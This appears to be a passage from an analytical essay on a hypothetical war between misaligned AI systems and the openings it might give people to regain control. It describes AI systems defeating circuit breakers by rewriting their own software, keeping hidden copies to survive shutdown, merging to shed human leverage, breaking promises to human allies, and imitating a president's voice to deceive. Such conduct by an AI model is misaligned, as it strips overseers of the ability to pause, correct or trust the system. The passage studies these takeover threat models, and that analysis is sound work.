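An AI system fighting such a war would have little reason to respect a circuit breaker meant to give people time to intervene. A circuit breaker that depends on the system's own software would fail once the system could change that software. One that cuts power to the system's data centres from outside might work if it did not control the power station and had no copies elsewhere. Two systems that wanted to avoid a destructive fight might build their own pauses, but these could last only milliseconds, too short for people to intervene.

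The incidents agreement has better prospects. Two misaligned systems would gain from avoiding accidental clashes, just as two navies do, and they could negotiate far more detailed rules than governments can. However, they would have no reason to include rules that protected people. Once they could talk to each other reliably, they might also agree to merge, which would remove the rivalry that gave people some leverage.

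People at both ends of the US-China channel could use it to plan a joint shutdown without the AI systems' cooperation. This might be the channel's most important use in a war between AI systems. A government that shuts down only its own system may fear handing victory to the other country's system, and a simultaneous shutdown removes that fear if each side can check what the other has done. The people involved would need a line that neither AI system could read, alter or cut. They would also need a reason to trust the voice at the other end, because an AI system that could imitate a president's voice could use the channel to deceive them.

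### Openings after a war between AI systems

Two AI systems could damage each other enough for people to regain some control. How much of its force the winner keeps depends mostly on how close the fight was. In Lanchester's model with equal numbers, a side whose units are four times as effective keeps 87% of its force, while one whose units are only 10% more effective keeps about 30%. A close fight would give people a better chance to regain control than a one-sided one, though it would probably do more damage to the power stations and factories that people also need.

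A weakened winner would rebuild. If it could double its strength every year, it would recover from 30% to its original level in about 21 months. If it doubled every month, it would recover in less than eight weeks, which is less time than governments took to agree on how to respond to the Hugging Face attack. The outcome depends on whether people can disarm the winner, or at least take control of its hardware, before it recovers.

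Damaged hardware would be slow to replace, because new chips take months to make and large power transformers can take years to replace. An AI system that had lost most of its data centres would depend on a few sites that people could find and disconnect. Hidden copies of the system would survive, but they would have very little computing power until they took over more machines. Governments could make that harder by guarding the remaining chips and keeping the winning system out of chip factories until they had searched for the copies.

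People might get more for their help while the war was still undecided. If a government's help raised a system's chance of winning from 40% to 60%, that help would be worth up to a fifth of what the system stood to gain by winning. A rival that needed the same help might offer more, or threaten to attack anyone who refused.

A system that promised to share power with its human allies would no longer need them once it had won, so it might break the promise. This is the commitment problem again. People would have to ask for something in advance that the winner could not easily take back, such as physical control over its power supply or a chance to inspect and alter its software. A system that was losing might accept such terms, but it might also hide a copy of itself that was not bound by them.

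Divisions among people would further weaken their ability to intervene. If each of ten countries could supply the factories an AI system needed, the system would have to persuade only one of them, and it would probably deal with whichever asked for the least. Countries that feared a rival's AI more than their own might help their own without asking for anything.

The prospect of human intervention could also make the war less likely. Take the earlier example in which two sides dispute something worth 100, the stronger one has an 80% chance of winning and each would lose 10 by fighting. Their range of possible deals is 20 wide. If a war would also give people a 20% chance of taking everything back from both systems, the expected value of fighting falls to 54 for the stronger side and 6 for the weaker, and the range widens to 40. The two systems have more reason to avoid a war if people would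 have a better chance of regaining control after it. Preparing to exploit a war between AI systems might therefore encourage them to make a deal, which would leave people facing two undamaged systems working together.

People would have fewer chances to intervene as robots replaced human workers, because an AI system that could maintain its own power stations would not need to buy anything from people or rely on them for repairs. The same would happen if people could no longer run essential services without AI. In 2015, Ukrainian engineers restored power within hours by operating switches by hand. A country whose electricity, communications and armed forces ran only through AI systems might have nobody who knew how to run them manually, and would then need the winning system's help to act against it.
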